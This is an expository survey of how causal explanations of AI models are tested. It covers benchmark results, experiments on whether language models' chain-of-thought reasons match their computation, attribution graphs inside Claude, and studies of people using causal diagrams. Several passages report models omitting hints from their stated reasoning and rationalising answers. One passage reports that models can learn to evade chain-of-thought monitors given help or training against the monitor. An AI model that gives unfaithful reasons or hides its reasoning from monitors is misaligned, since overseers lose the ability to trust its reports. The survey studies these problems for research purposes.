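*Error distance* measures how far a predicted effect is from the reference effect. Suppose a master's degree changes a model's probabilities for the three grades of applicant by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, and a method predicts −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1. The measure is the average of three numbers:

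- The cosine distance, which depends only on the direction of the two effects, is 0.02.
- The straight-line distance between them is 0.14.
- The difference between their overall sizes is 0.13.

The error distance is therefore about 0.10. If the method had predicted the exact opposite of the true effect, it would be 0.92.

*Order-faithfulness* measures whether a method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect. Suppose a professional certificate truly changes the same probabilities by −0.1, 0 and +0.1, but the method predicts −0.25, +0.05 and +0.2. The method is right that the degree raises the probability of the middle grade more than the certificate does. It is wrong about the other two grades, because the degree actually lowers the probability of the lowest grade more and raises that of the highest grade more, so its score is 1/3. Random guesses would score about 0.5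 if there were no ties. The measure ignores the size of the numbers, so it suits methods whose scores have no natural unit.

Seven of the eight methods explain individual predictions. Five of these use matching. They find three existing texts that have the desired value of the concept and are otherwise similar to the original, then compare the model's outputs. The table gives averages over the datasets and models.

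| Method | How it works | Error distance (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Matches texts using a DeBERTa model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Matches texts by the estimated probabilities of all their concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Matches texts whose other concepts appear to be the same | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Matches texts by general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
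| PT Match | Matches texts using a DeBERTa model not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | Asks the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Removes linear traces of the concept from inside the model | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The figures for LEACE cover only the disease dataset and the three trained models. The eighth method, ConceptShap, uses Shapley values to rank concepts over a whole dataset.

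The best method, FT Match, still gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, and its lead may partly reflect which models it had to explain. It uses a trained DeBERTa model to find similar texts, which gives it an advantage when explaining another trained DeBERTa, where it scored 0.16 and 0.88. For GPT-4o, it scored 0.48 and 0.70, not far ahead of matching by general meaning, which scored 0.53 and 0.67. For Llama-3.1, the two methods were almost level.

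Toker and colleagues also list the three most influential concepts for one model in each dataset. Every method missed at least one of these concepts. FT Match identified all three symptoms that most influenced DeBERTa's diagnoses, but it missed the nurse's department for Qwen-2.5 and the applicant's race for GPT-4o. Edits by Gemini also missed race, so an employer who relied on either method to audit GPT-4o would not have learned that race was the third most influential concept, after experience and education.

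That result may mainly reflect GPT-4o's reaction to different qualifications, not to race itself. In the CV graph, race affects education, which in turn affects experience and several other concepts, and the reference effect of race includes all of these changes. The graphs could be used to separate the direct and indirect effects, but these scores are based only on the total effect, so a method could get a perfect score on LIBERTy without describing any pathway correctly.

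### Why edits by a language model lost their lead

Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that edits by a language model gave the best explanations on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think this was because the reference answers were also edits, made by people. A person and a language model asked to change what a short review says about the food will make much the same changes, so the comparison tested how well the language model imitated human editors.

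An editor who makes James a woman will probably change the name and stated gender but leave the nurse in psychiatry. In LIBERTy's reference, the nurse also moves to intensive care. Department has a large effect on violence in this dataset, so the edit misses an important part of gender's total effect. Matching can capture that part, because the women it finds come from the same artificial population and tend to work in the departments the equations assign to women.

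Telling Gemini about the graph didn't help much. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CVs with the three trained models. They chose the prompt that specifies which concepts must stay fixed and which may change in response, and describe it as the best. But in their results it scored 0.57 and 0.54, while a prompt listing all the concepts, with a warning that some may need adjusting, scored 0.54 and 0.58. FT Match averaged about 0.28 and 0.79 on the same models and texts, so a better choice of prompt would not have changed the outcome. None of the prompts included the equations or the noise, which Gemini would have needed to work out the reference counterfactual.

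The disease results suggest that missed pathways aren't the whole explanation. Five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom in the graph, so an edit that changes only the given symptom should usually be right. Yet Gemini's edits did worst on this dataset, with scores of 0.67 and 0.36.

Some of the error might come from the references. GPT-4o rewrites the whole text for each counterfactual, and details that aren't concepts in the graph can change too. For example, James says he trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, but his female counterpart says she began as a licensed practical nurse. If a model reacts to that detail, its reaction is counted in the "effect of gender". But this would add error to every method's score, so it doesn't explain why edits did so much worse than matching.

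### Faithful to the model, wrong about its world

Since Toker and colleagues wrote the equations for the outcomes too, they could compare each model's sensitivity to a concept with the concept's true effect. They measured sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in the model's class probabilities and averaging over texts. These are some of the results for workplace violence:

| Concept | True effect in the artificial world | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-4o |
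|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| Age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

A faithful account of GPT-4o would rank race above both gender and age, but it would be wrong about violence in this world, where gender and age each matter more than twice as much as race. A faithful account of Qwen-2.5 would be roughly right about both the model and this world. However, the table gives only the sizes of the effects, so a model could match them and still get the direction wrong.

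GPT-4o never saw data from this world, so its errors here are not surprising. But a model trained on the data can also get the effects wrong. In the CV dataset, the true effect of experience is 0.87 and that of gender is 0.37. For DeBERTa, which was trained on those CVs, the effects are 0.29 and 0.43. A manager who read a faithful explanation of DeBERTa could conclude that gender affects an applicant's quality more than experience does, when experience has more than twice the effect of gender in the dataset's equations.

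Toker and colleagues suggest that the language models they didn't train are less sensitive to demographic concepts because their developers adjusted them to avoid bias. The table only partly supports this, since GPT-4o was more sensitive to a nurse's race than any other model was. Llama-3.1's sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts in this dataset, including department and years of service, which looks more like low sensitivity across the whole task than a correction for bias.

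The disease dataset gives the clearest case of an explanation that is faithful to the model but doesn't describe a cause in the world. Its graph has arrows from the disease to the symptoms. Adding sensitivity to light to a post can make a model more likely to predict migraine, so an explanation that cites this symptom is faithful. But wearing dark glasses to relieve the sensitivity doesn't cure the migraine. Bjøru and colleagues note more generally that a model's prediction always depends causally on its input, while the outcome it predicts rarely does.

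### How far the results carry

LIBERTy's synthetic texts don't always contain the concepts they should. Thirteen people checked a sample and could find or infer 94 per cent of the concept values overall, but only 85 per cent in the CVs. If a concept is missing from a text, changing its value may have no effect on a model because of the text, not the model. The checkers found the counterfactuals believable, giving them an average score of 4.4 out of 5.

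The graphs are also assumptions. Toker and colleagues based one on a study of nurses in Minnesota and the others on general statistical patterns. They argue that the graphs don't have to be realistic, because the benchmark tests whether an explanation is true of a model, and a model's behaviour in an artificial world is still real behaviour. This is a good defence of the individual scores but a weaker one of the ranking of methods, since matching might do worse in a world where similar texts are harder to find. Three handmade graphs are too few to show whether it would. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) randomly generates causal models, along with data and correct answers, which allows tests under many conditions. It grades methods that estimate causal effects, not explanations of a model, but a benchmark for explanations could use the same approach.

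The models being explained are all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Matching needs only a model's outputs, so researchers could repeat the matching tests on current systems. LEACE requires access to a model's internal representations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

### Tables and time series

Tests on tabular data are easier to build, but their results depend heavily on how the designers define a correct answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a neural network on three inputs, each with 101 possible levels, and defined an input's importance as the change in the network's output when that input drops by one level. They then scored six methods by how closely their shares of importance overlapped with the true shares, where 1 is perfect. Plain gradients scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64, a version of SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

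The score of 0.98 is unsurprising, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, and the benchmark's correct answers are the effects of tiny changes. The low scores of SHAP and Integrated Gradients fit Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that both are a poor guide to the effects of small changes, but these scores don't show that the methods are bad at dividing credit for the whole prediction, which is their purpose.

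*CAS* (2026) grades Shapley values against the right target, but the result also depends on how well the model learned the outcome. It simulates an outcome that depends on three yes-or-no interventions, with no, moderate or strong interaction between them. Because there are only eight possible combinations, it can calculate the true Shapley values exactly. It compares these with the values from a random forest, a common type of predictive model, fitted to the data. If the two disagree, the forest may have learned the outcome badly, in which case a faithful explanation of the forest would be marked wrong.

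*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is closer to an explanation by pathways. Its method runs Integrated Gradients along a causal graph and separates each input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs. For the economist's linear price forecast, it would give the same contributions as Wright's products. In a simulation with known equations, the method ranked inputs by their true causal effects about as accurately as causal Shapley values did, and it took minutes instead of hours. Both methods received the true equations, so the test measures how well they work when the user's causal knowledge is perfect.

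*ReplaySCM* (2026) gives language models the results of some interventions on a system of true-or-false variables and asks them to write a working causal model of the system. It then runs each causal model under new interventions to check whether it predicts what happens. The benchmark tests whether language models can discover a mechanism, but it doesn't test whether they can explain a forecast.

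Explanation methods are harder to test on time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues made their series from pictures of artificial birds, by tracing each outline and recording its distance from a central point. Removing a wing from the picture changes a known stretch of the series, and the resulting change in a classifier's output gives the wing's true importance. The best method was RISE, which hides random stretches of the series and records how the output changes. Its results had an overlap of 0.52 with the true importances. SHAP's had an overlap of 0.007, possibly because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate input.

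The task was to recognise the type of bird, though, not to forecast a value. In a forecast of shop prices, a change in this month's oil price would also change next month's freight costs, and the answer key would have to include those later effects. None of these benchmarks tests explanations of forecasts in which causes act over time.

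## Experiments on language models' stated reasons and internal computation

A language model can forecast next month's inflation and give reasons for its forecast. The reasons may link oil, freight and wages as plausibly as an economist would, and still have nothing to do with how the model arrived at the number. Psychologists found the same problem in people decades ago, and many tests of language models use a similar design to theirs. The experimenter secretly changes something that influences the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it.

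### People who explain their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised pairs of words. The researchers had chosen some pairs to prompt particular answers later. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

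In another experiment, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

A third experiment suggests where such explanations come from. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the extract's emotional impact, yet 86 per cent of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. If people give the same account whether or not they experienced the supposed cause, they are probably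 not getting it by observing their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people rely on general theories about what usually causes what. An account based on such theories is faithful only when the real cause also happens to be plausible.

The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Comparing groups can't show which individuals were influenced. If 10 per cent of students would have said "Tide" anyway, half of those who said it after learning the word pair may have given their real reason. Critics later reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Bellows and found evidence that people have some access to the causes of their judgments.

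Choice blindness experiments can show that an individual has given a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps immediately and at most 26 per cent in all.

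Participants' reasons for choosing the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been the reasons for their choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, for example that the woman was smiling when the one in the swapped photo was solemn, so they had kept some memory of the original choice. Hall and colleagues did the same with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010). Tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

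### Adding a hint and reading the reasons

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. The reasons a model writes can therefore affect its answer only if they come before it. Reasons written before the answer are known as a *chain of thought*. A chain of thought may have no effect on the answer, though, and it can leave out something that did affect it.

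Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 2.5 per cent. A researcher then adds a line to the prompt saying that a senior analyst expects 4 per cent, and the forecast changes to 4 per cent. If the model's reasons still mention only oil and wages, they omit the cause of the change. This is a cleaner test than Nisbett and Wilson could run on people, because the researcher can give the same model the same question with and without the hint. Unless the difference is due to randomness in the output, the hint changed this answer.

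The best-known early experiment of this kind is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023). In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always labelled "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 reasoning tasks, hidden influences like this lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

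*Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same but cut models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. If a model gives the same answer without half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. The results varied with the model and the task, so no single figure can describe how faithful a model's reasoning is.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the written reasons, while Turpin and colleagues tested whether those reasons leave out an important cause. In the inflation example, deleting the paragraph about oil and wages might change the forecast. But if the model wrote that paragraph to arrive at the analyst's 4 per cent, a reader would still not learn why the forecast was so high.

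The models in those experiments had little or no special training in reasoning. Newer *reasoning models* learn to write long chains of thought before they answer, and many people hoped that these would be more faithful. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving reasoning models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) treats such gaps between written reasoning and computation as an established concern.

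*Lie to Me* cites a more favourable comparison, in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. However, the comparison used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer, and one set of exam questions.

How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. In an experiment on 445 logic puzzles that *Lie to Me* also describes, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. One possible explanation is that a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the puzzle, so the model discusses it, whereas a helpful hint fits and needs no comment. If forecasts work the same way, a model's stated reasons would be most likely to omit an influence that agrees with the rest of the prompt,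 such as an analyst's guess of 4 per cent when the other evidence makes that figure look reasonable.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained *probes*, simple programs that predict something from a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use the hint. They found that probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as another language model that read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the language model.

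This suggests that much of what determines the answer is already in place before the model writes its first word, but the written reasoning could still affect the answer. For example, a probe might detect that the question is too hard for the model, which makes the model likely to follow the hint later. The model might still use the reasoning to get from the hint to the answer. Testing this would require changing the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did.

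### When a model needs its written steps

A common objection to these experiments is that their hints are too easy. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, which is enough to copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but not enough for a long calculation. For that, it has to write out intermediate results and read them back. The written steps are then part of the mechanism that produces the answer, and a monitor who reads them can see that part.

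Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this reply in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to work out the answer from the hint instead of copying it. The written reasoning then usually showed that the model had used the hint. Models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

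This is good evidence that people can learn something from written reasoning, even if it is often incomplete. But it applies to tasks that a model can't do without writing, and many forecasts don't require it. A model can probably guess whether a borrower will default after reading the application once, in which case it doesn't have to use the reasons it writes. Which tasks require writing also changes as models improve, because a stronger model may be able to do in one step what a weaker one had to write out.

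*Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, roughly how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Reasoning that appears faithful can still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor. Users of the newest models therefore can't assume that better answers come with written reasons that are a better guide to them.

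Users can still test a written reason without access to the model's internals. If a model forecasts that a borrower will probably default and the stated reason is an old bankruptcy, the user can remove the bankruptcy from the application and run the model again. If the forecast barely changes, the bankruptcy had little influence on its own. This method only tests causes that someone thinks to check, so researchers have tried to find others by tracing the model's computation.

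### Attribution graphs, step by step

Language models contain *attention* layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and, between them, layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each position. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that replaces the neurons with parts that are easier to interpret and graphs how these parts produce one token.

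1. **Train a replacement.** A second network learns to reproduce the output of the neuron layers using *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as the city of Dallas or a number that ends in 6. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token on average.
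2. **Fit it to one prompt.** The replacement isn't perfect, so the method adds an error term wherever it differs from the original. It also copies the original's attention patterns and holds them fixed. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. **Draw the arrows.** Each arrow's value is the strength of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection.
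4. **Remove the minor parts.** The full graph can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps those with the most influence on the output. It can usually remove about 90 per cent of the nodes while losing only 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.
5. **Group and label.** Researchers look at texts in which each feature is active, give it a name and group features that play the same role.
6. **Test the result on the original model.** Researchers suppress a group of features and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

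Suppose a feature for "6 + 9" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 on a feature for "the sum ends in 5", so the arrow between them is worth 3. If another feature contributes 2 and an error term contributes 1, the total input to the second feature is 6, of which the graph explains 5. Ameisen and colleagues measure influence over several steps by multiplying the arrows along each path and adding up the paths. This applies Wright's rule from 1918 to the inside of a language model, except that they ignore minus signs and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1.

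Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with the features for "capital", from Texas to Austin. It also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if its answer depended on the longer path.

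### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with "95". Ameisen and colleagues found that it uses several parallel paths to do this. One path uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Others use the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is around 92. Late in the computation, the model combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. This differs from the method people learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

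The interventions mostly support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit of 36, the whole final-digit path weakened, but the features for approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the approximate-size features did not affect the final-digit path. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 instead should have made the model add 6 to 6 for the last digit and answer 92, but it answered 91.

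When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it isn't how the model got its answer, so the explanation is a rationalisation. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from texts that describe the school method, but learned to do addition separately, by being trained to predict the right number. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's students explained their reactions by describing what usually causes such reactions rather than what had caused theirs.

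The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the example does not show that a model's written reasoning is worthless, although some people take it that way. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could have used those words when it wrote the tens digit, and the school method might then have been part of how it reached 95.

### What the graphs miss

Attribution graphs are open to Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, because the graphs describe a replacement model that imitates the original. Without its corrections, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The test excluded the easiest predictions by using only cases in which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement's average reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.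 The corrections make the output match exactly on a given prompt, but they don't ensure that the replacement computes it in the same way as the original.

Interventions on the original model partly answer the objection. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from that model and compared the effects on other features with the influences shown in the graph. The two rankings of influence had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A change also had reasonably similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains, which is a problem for explanations by pathways.

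Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe their published examples as success cases that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some failures come from holding attention fixed. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the correct option was "(B) 1945". The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. The graph for a forecast could have the same gap if the important step is choosing which figure in a long document to use.

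Other limits of the graphs come from the features. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with strange spelling and capital letters, almost everything in that part of the graph was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can matter. Claude has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when it recognises a name, and it may give a false answer when they are suppressed by mistake.

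Researchers can also err when they name features. Anthropic reports that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness are active when Claude gives the opposite of "small" in different languages, so some features seem to represent concepts rather than particular words. But when Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no single feature was active for all of them. Even in arithmetic, where they could check every two-digit sum, they at first mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature.

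Anthropic's researchers have since extended the graphs to show why attention moves information where it does. This let them confirm some hypotheses they couldn't check with the original method, but they say many questions about attention remain open.

More recent work applies similar ideas to written reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a system that translates the activity at successive layers of a model into words for each token in a chain of thought. These traces show where an idea appears and whether it reaches the output. A classifier then uses them to detect unfaithful reasoning, and the method also worked on other datasets and types of model. The classifier can succeed by finding patterns that tend to accompany unfaithful reasoning, so its success doesn't prove that the words correctly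 describe the computation.

### A graph of concepts from a model's behaviour

A doctor who wants to know how a model distinguishes migraine from influenza has little use for hundreds of features behind a single token. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to produce one graph for the whole task, using concepts a doctor would recognise. Their graphs run from the text to the concepts the model finds in it, and then to the prediction. The method has four phases, none of which looks inside the model.

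The model under study labels every text, and its labels replace the correct ones. If it diagnoses sinusitis in a patient who has migraine, the text is labelled sinusitis, because the aim is to explain the model's diagnoses rather than the patient's illness.

The model reads small batches of texts from each class and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light. For every text, it then marks which classes each concept supports. With three diseases, a concept can support any combination of them, including none or all, so it has eight possible values. The method drops concepts that rarely favour some diseases over others.

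The original texts don't contain enough combinations of concepts, so the model rewrites them to create counterfactuals. For example, it might change "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes a sign of migraine. The same model then marks the concepts in the new text. The method keeps the text if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. Otherwise, the model tries again up to five times. Each original text starts a chain of eleven rounds, and every concept is due for a change in each round.

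A causal discovery program infers the arrows of a graph from the combined data. Unlike most such programs, it allows loops, since nobody knows whether concepts inside a language model influence each other in both directions. The researchers require that the prediction have no outgoing arrows and that the text affect the prediction only through the concepts.

They applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, which are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The models made diagnoses from 1,448 patients' posts in the LIBERTy benchmark, classified 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative, and judged which of two replies to a Reddit question was better. For the last task, the researchers made a separate graph for each question, because what makes a reply about food good may not matter in a reply about programming.

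There is no correct graph to compare with, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested how well the direct causes of the model's answer, the concepts with arrows into it, predicted that answer. They compared the direct causes with every set of concepts that left out at least one direct cause. The table gives the share of the model's own answers that the direct causes predicted correctly, with the average for the other sets in brackets.

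| Model | Disease (three classes) | Film reviews (two classes) | Better reply (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.67 (0.61) | 0.80 (0.77) | 0.79 (0.74) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 (0.59) | 0.84 (0.78) | 0.83 (0.78) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 (0.56) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.62) |

The direct causes always did better than the average alternative set, but only by 2 to 8 percentage points, and that average is easy to beat because it includes very small sets. For Qwen's diagnoses, the direct causes were among the three best sets in only half of the test rounds. About a third of each model's diagnoses remain unpredicted, so either the graphs omit something important or the simple statistical formula can't capture how the concepts combine.

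Prediction is also weak evidence about causes. The researchers ran the same test on the concepts themselves, and the supposed causes of each concept again predicted it better than the average alternative did. But a barometer reading predicts air pressure well without causing it, and an effect of a concept could also predict that concept better than its causes do. A stronger test would change a concept and check whether the prediction changes as the graph implies. This test could use the disease posts, because LIBERTy includes counterfactual versions of them that the model under study didn't write.

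As the researchers added more rewritten texts, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen eventually stopped changing, but those for gpt-oss continued to change slightly.

In the disease task, all three models named fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and sensitivity to light, and two of them added fatigue. These match symptoms in the equations behind the dataset. The arrows between the concepts differed from model to model. For film reviews, the concepts differed too. Gemini's were enjoyment, fulfilment, execution, sincerity and focus, while gpt-oss's included recommendation, tone and overall quality. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on different reasoning. But the models may have used different words for similar things, especially as the researchers extracted the concepts only once and the result can depend on which texts were in the same batch. "Enjoyment"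 and "overall quality" also come close to restating that a review is positive, so they don't explain much.

The method's main weakness is that the model under study performs nearly every step. It names the concepts, marks them in each text, writes the counterfactuals and judges whether they are acceptable. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in these steps can carry through to the graph, and they suggest that people or other models check them. The experiments on people show two ways in which relying on the model could go wrong.

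First, a model may fail to name an important cause, as the shoppers failed to name the position of the stockings. In the Reddit task, swapping the order of the two replies changed the verdict in more than 30 per cent of cases. Yet the models' concepts for the food questions were qualities such as clarity, relevance and practicality, and did not include the order of the replies. The researchers knew about this influence and balanced it out by presenting every pair in both orders. This keeps the order from distorting the other arrows, but the explanation still omits a major cause of the verdicts.

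Second, the graph's arrows may point the wrong way. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, and said that this had made them like him less. These qualities were essentially the same in both versions, so their dislike of the teacher had lowered their ratings of them. A language model might similarly form an overall impression of a film review and then mark its "execution" or "sincerity" as negative to match. The concepts would predict the model's verdict well, even if the overall impression had produced both. The graph would still show the concepts as causes of the verdict, because the researchers ruled out in advance any arrow from the prediction to a concept.

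## Experiments on people who use causal explanations

Researchers usually judge a causal graph by whether its arrows are correct, and seldom check whether people make better decisions after seeing it. A few psychologists have tested this, mostly by asking members of the public short questions online. In several of their experiments, people who saw a correct causal diagram gave worse answers than people who saw no diagram.

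### Correct diagrams and worse answers

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 Americans to help Jane, a student who didn't want to gain weight in her first year at college. They could advise her to take a 30-minute walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid going out with friends or watch less television. The researchers counted diet as the correct answer because it affects weight most directly. One group saw only the question, a second also read a short text about the causes of weight gain, and a third saw the same causes in a diagram with a plus or minus sign on each arrow.

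Of the people who saw only the question, 88.8 per cent chose diet, the correct answer. The share was 82.7 per cent with the text and 80.1 per cent with the diagram, so the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with the question alone as with the diagram. Most people who answered incorrectly chose the walk. Avoiding friends was the choice of 4.4 per cent of those who saw the diagram and 0.9 per cent of those who saw only the question.

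These people may have read the diagram correctly, since it showed exercise as a cause of weight and friends as an indirect cause. But one short walk a week is less exercise than was recommended in the diagram, and the signs on the arrows showed only the direction of each effect, not that diet usually matters more.

A question about diabetes gave the opposite result. Bob has type 2 diabetes, wants to avoid insulin injections and is about to meet his friends for hamburgers. The best advice was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride. Among people without diabetes, 69.9 per cent chose this when they saw only the question, and 86.6 per cent chose it when they also saw a diagram. Zheng and colleagues repeated both experiments with new participants, then added questions about preventing diabetes and about making retirement savings less risky. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.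 The diabetes rows exclude people with diabetes.

| Question | People | Question only | With text | With diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1,718 | 88.8 | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Weight, repeated | 567 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 77.4 |
| Managing diabetes | 559 | 69.9 | not tested | 86.6 |
| Managing diabetes, repeated | 320 | 66.9 | not tested | 86.6 |
| Preventing diabetes | 503 | 68.9 | 56.8 | 74.7 |
| Retirement savings | 575 | 70.3 | 58.0 (text and diagram combined) | |

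Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information can help with unfamiliar problems and hurt with familiar ones. The repeated experiments make the results for weight and for managing diabetes look reliable. The results for preventing diabetes fit the conclusion less well. The improvement with the diagram was small and could have been due to chance, and people who read the text did worse than those who saw only the question, although the subject was unfamiliar to most of them.

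The participants could read the diagrams. When Zheng and colleagues asked about invented systems, such as a conveyor belt with coloured switches or aliens who plant thoughts in each other's minds, about 80 per cent of answers were correct. On the real-world questions, 57.5 per cent were correct with text and 65.2 per cent with a diagram. The researchers take the lower scores on real-world questions as evidence that people struggle to combine causal information with what they already know. But those questions may also have been harder in other ways, for example because a reader had to work out that a savings account counts as a less volatile investment.

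### Showing only the relevant path

Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, suspected that the earlier diagrams contained too much information irrelevant to the decision. They started with a large diagram of the causes of body weight, adapted from a British government map of obesity with more than 100 variables. For each question, they made a short diagram with only the arrows that led to the best answer. Later experiments used twelve everyday topics, including income tax, buying a house and giving to charity. The full diagrams for these topics had 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows.

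The table gives the percentage of participants' answers that matched the researchers' best answer.

| Experiment | People | No diagram | Full diagram | Relevant paths only | Full diagram, relevant paths highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 263 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 84.1 | |
| Twelve topics | 300 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | |
| Weight, with highlighting | 253 | 65.4 | 61.5 | | 75.7 |
| Twelve topics, with highlighting | 300 | 65.8 | 65.1 | | 81.1 |
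| Twelve topics, with additions | 400 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 74.6 | |

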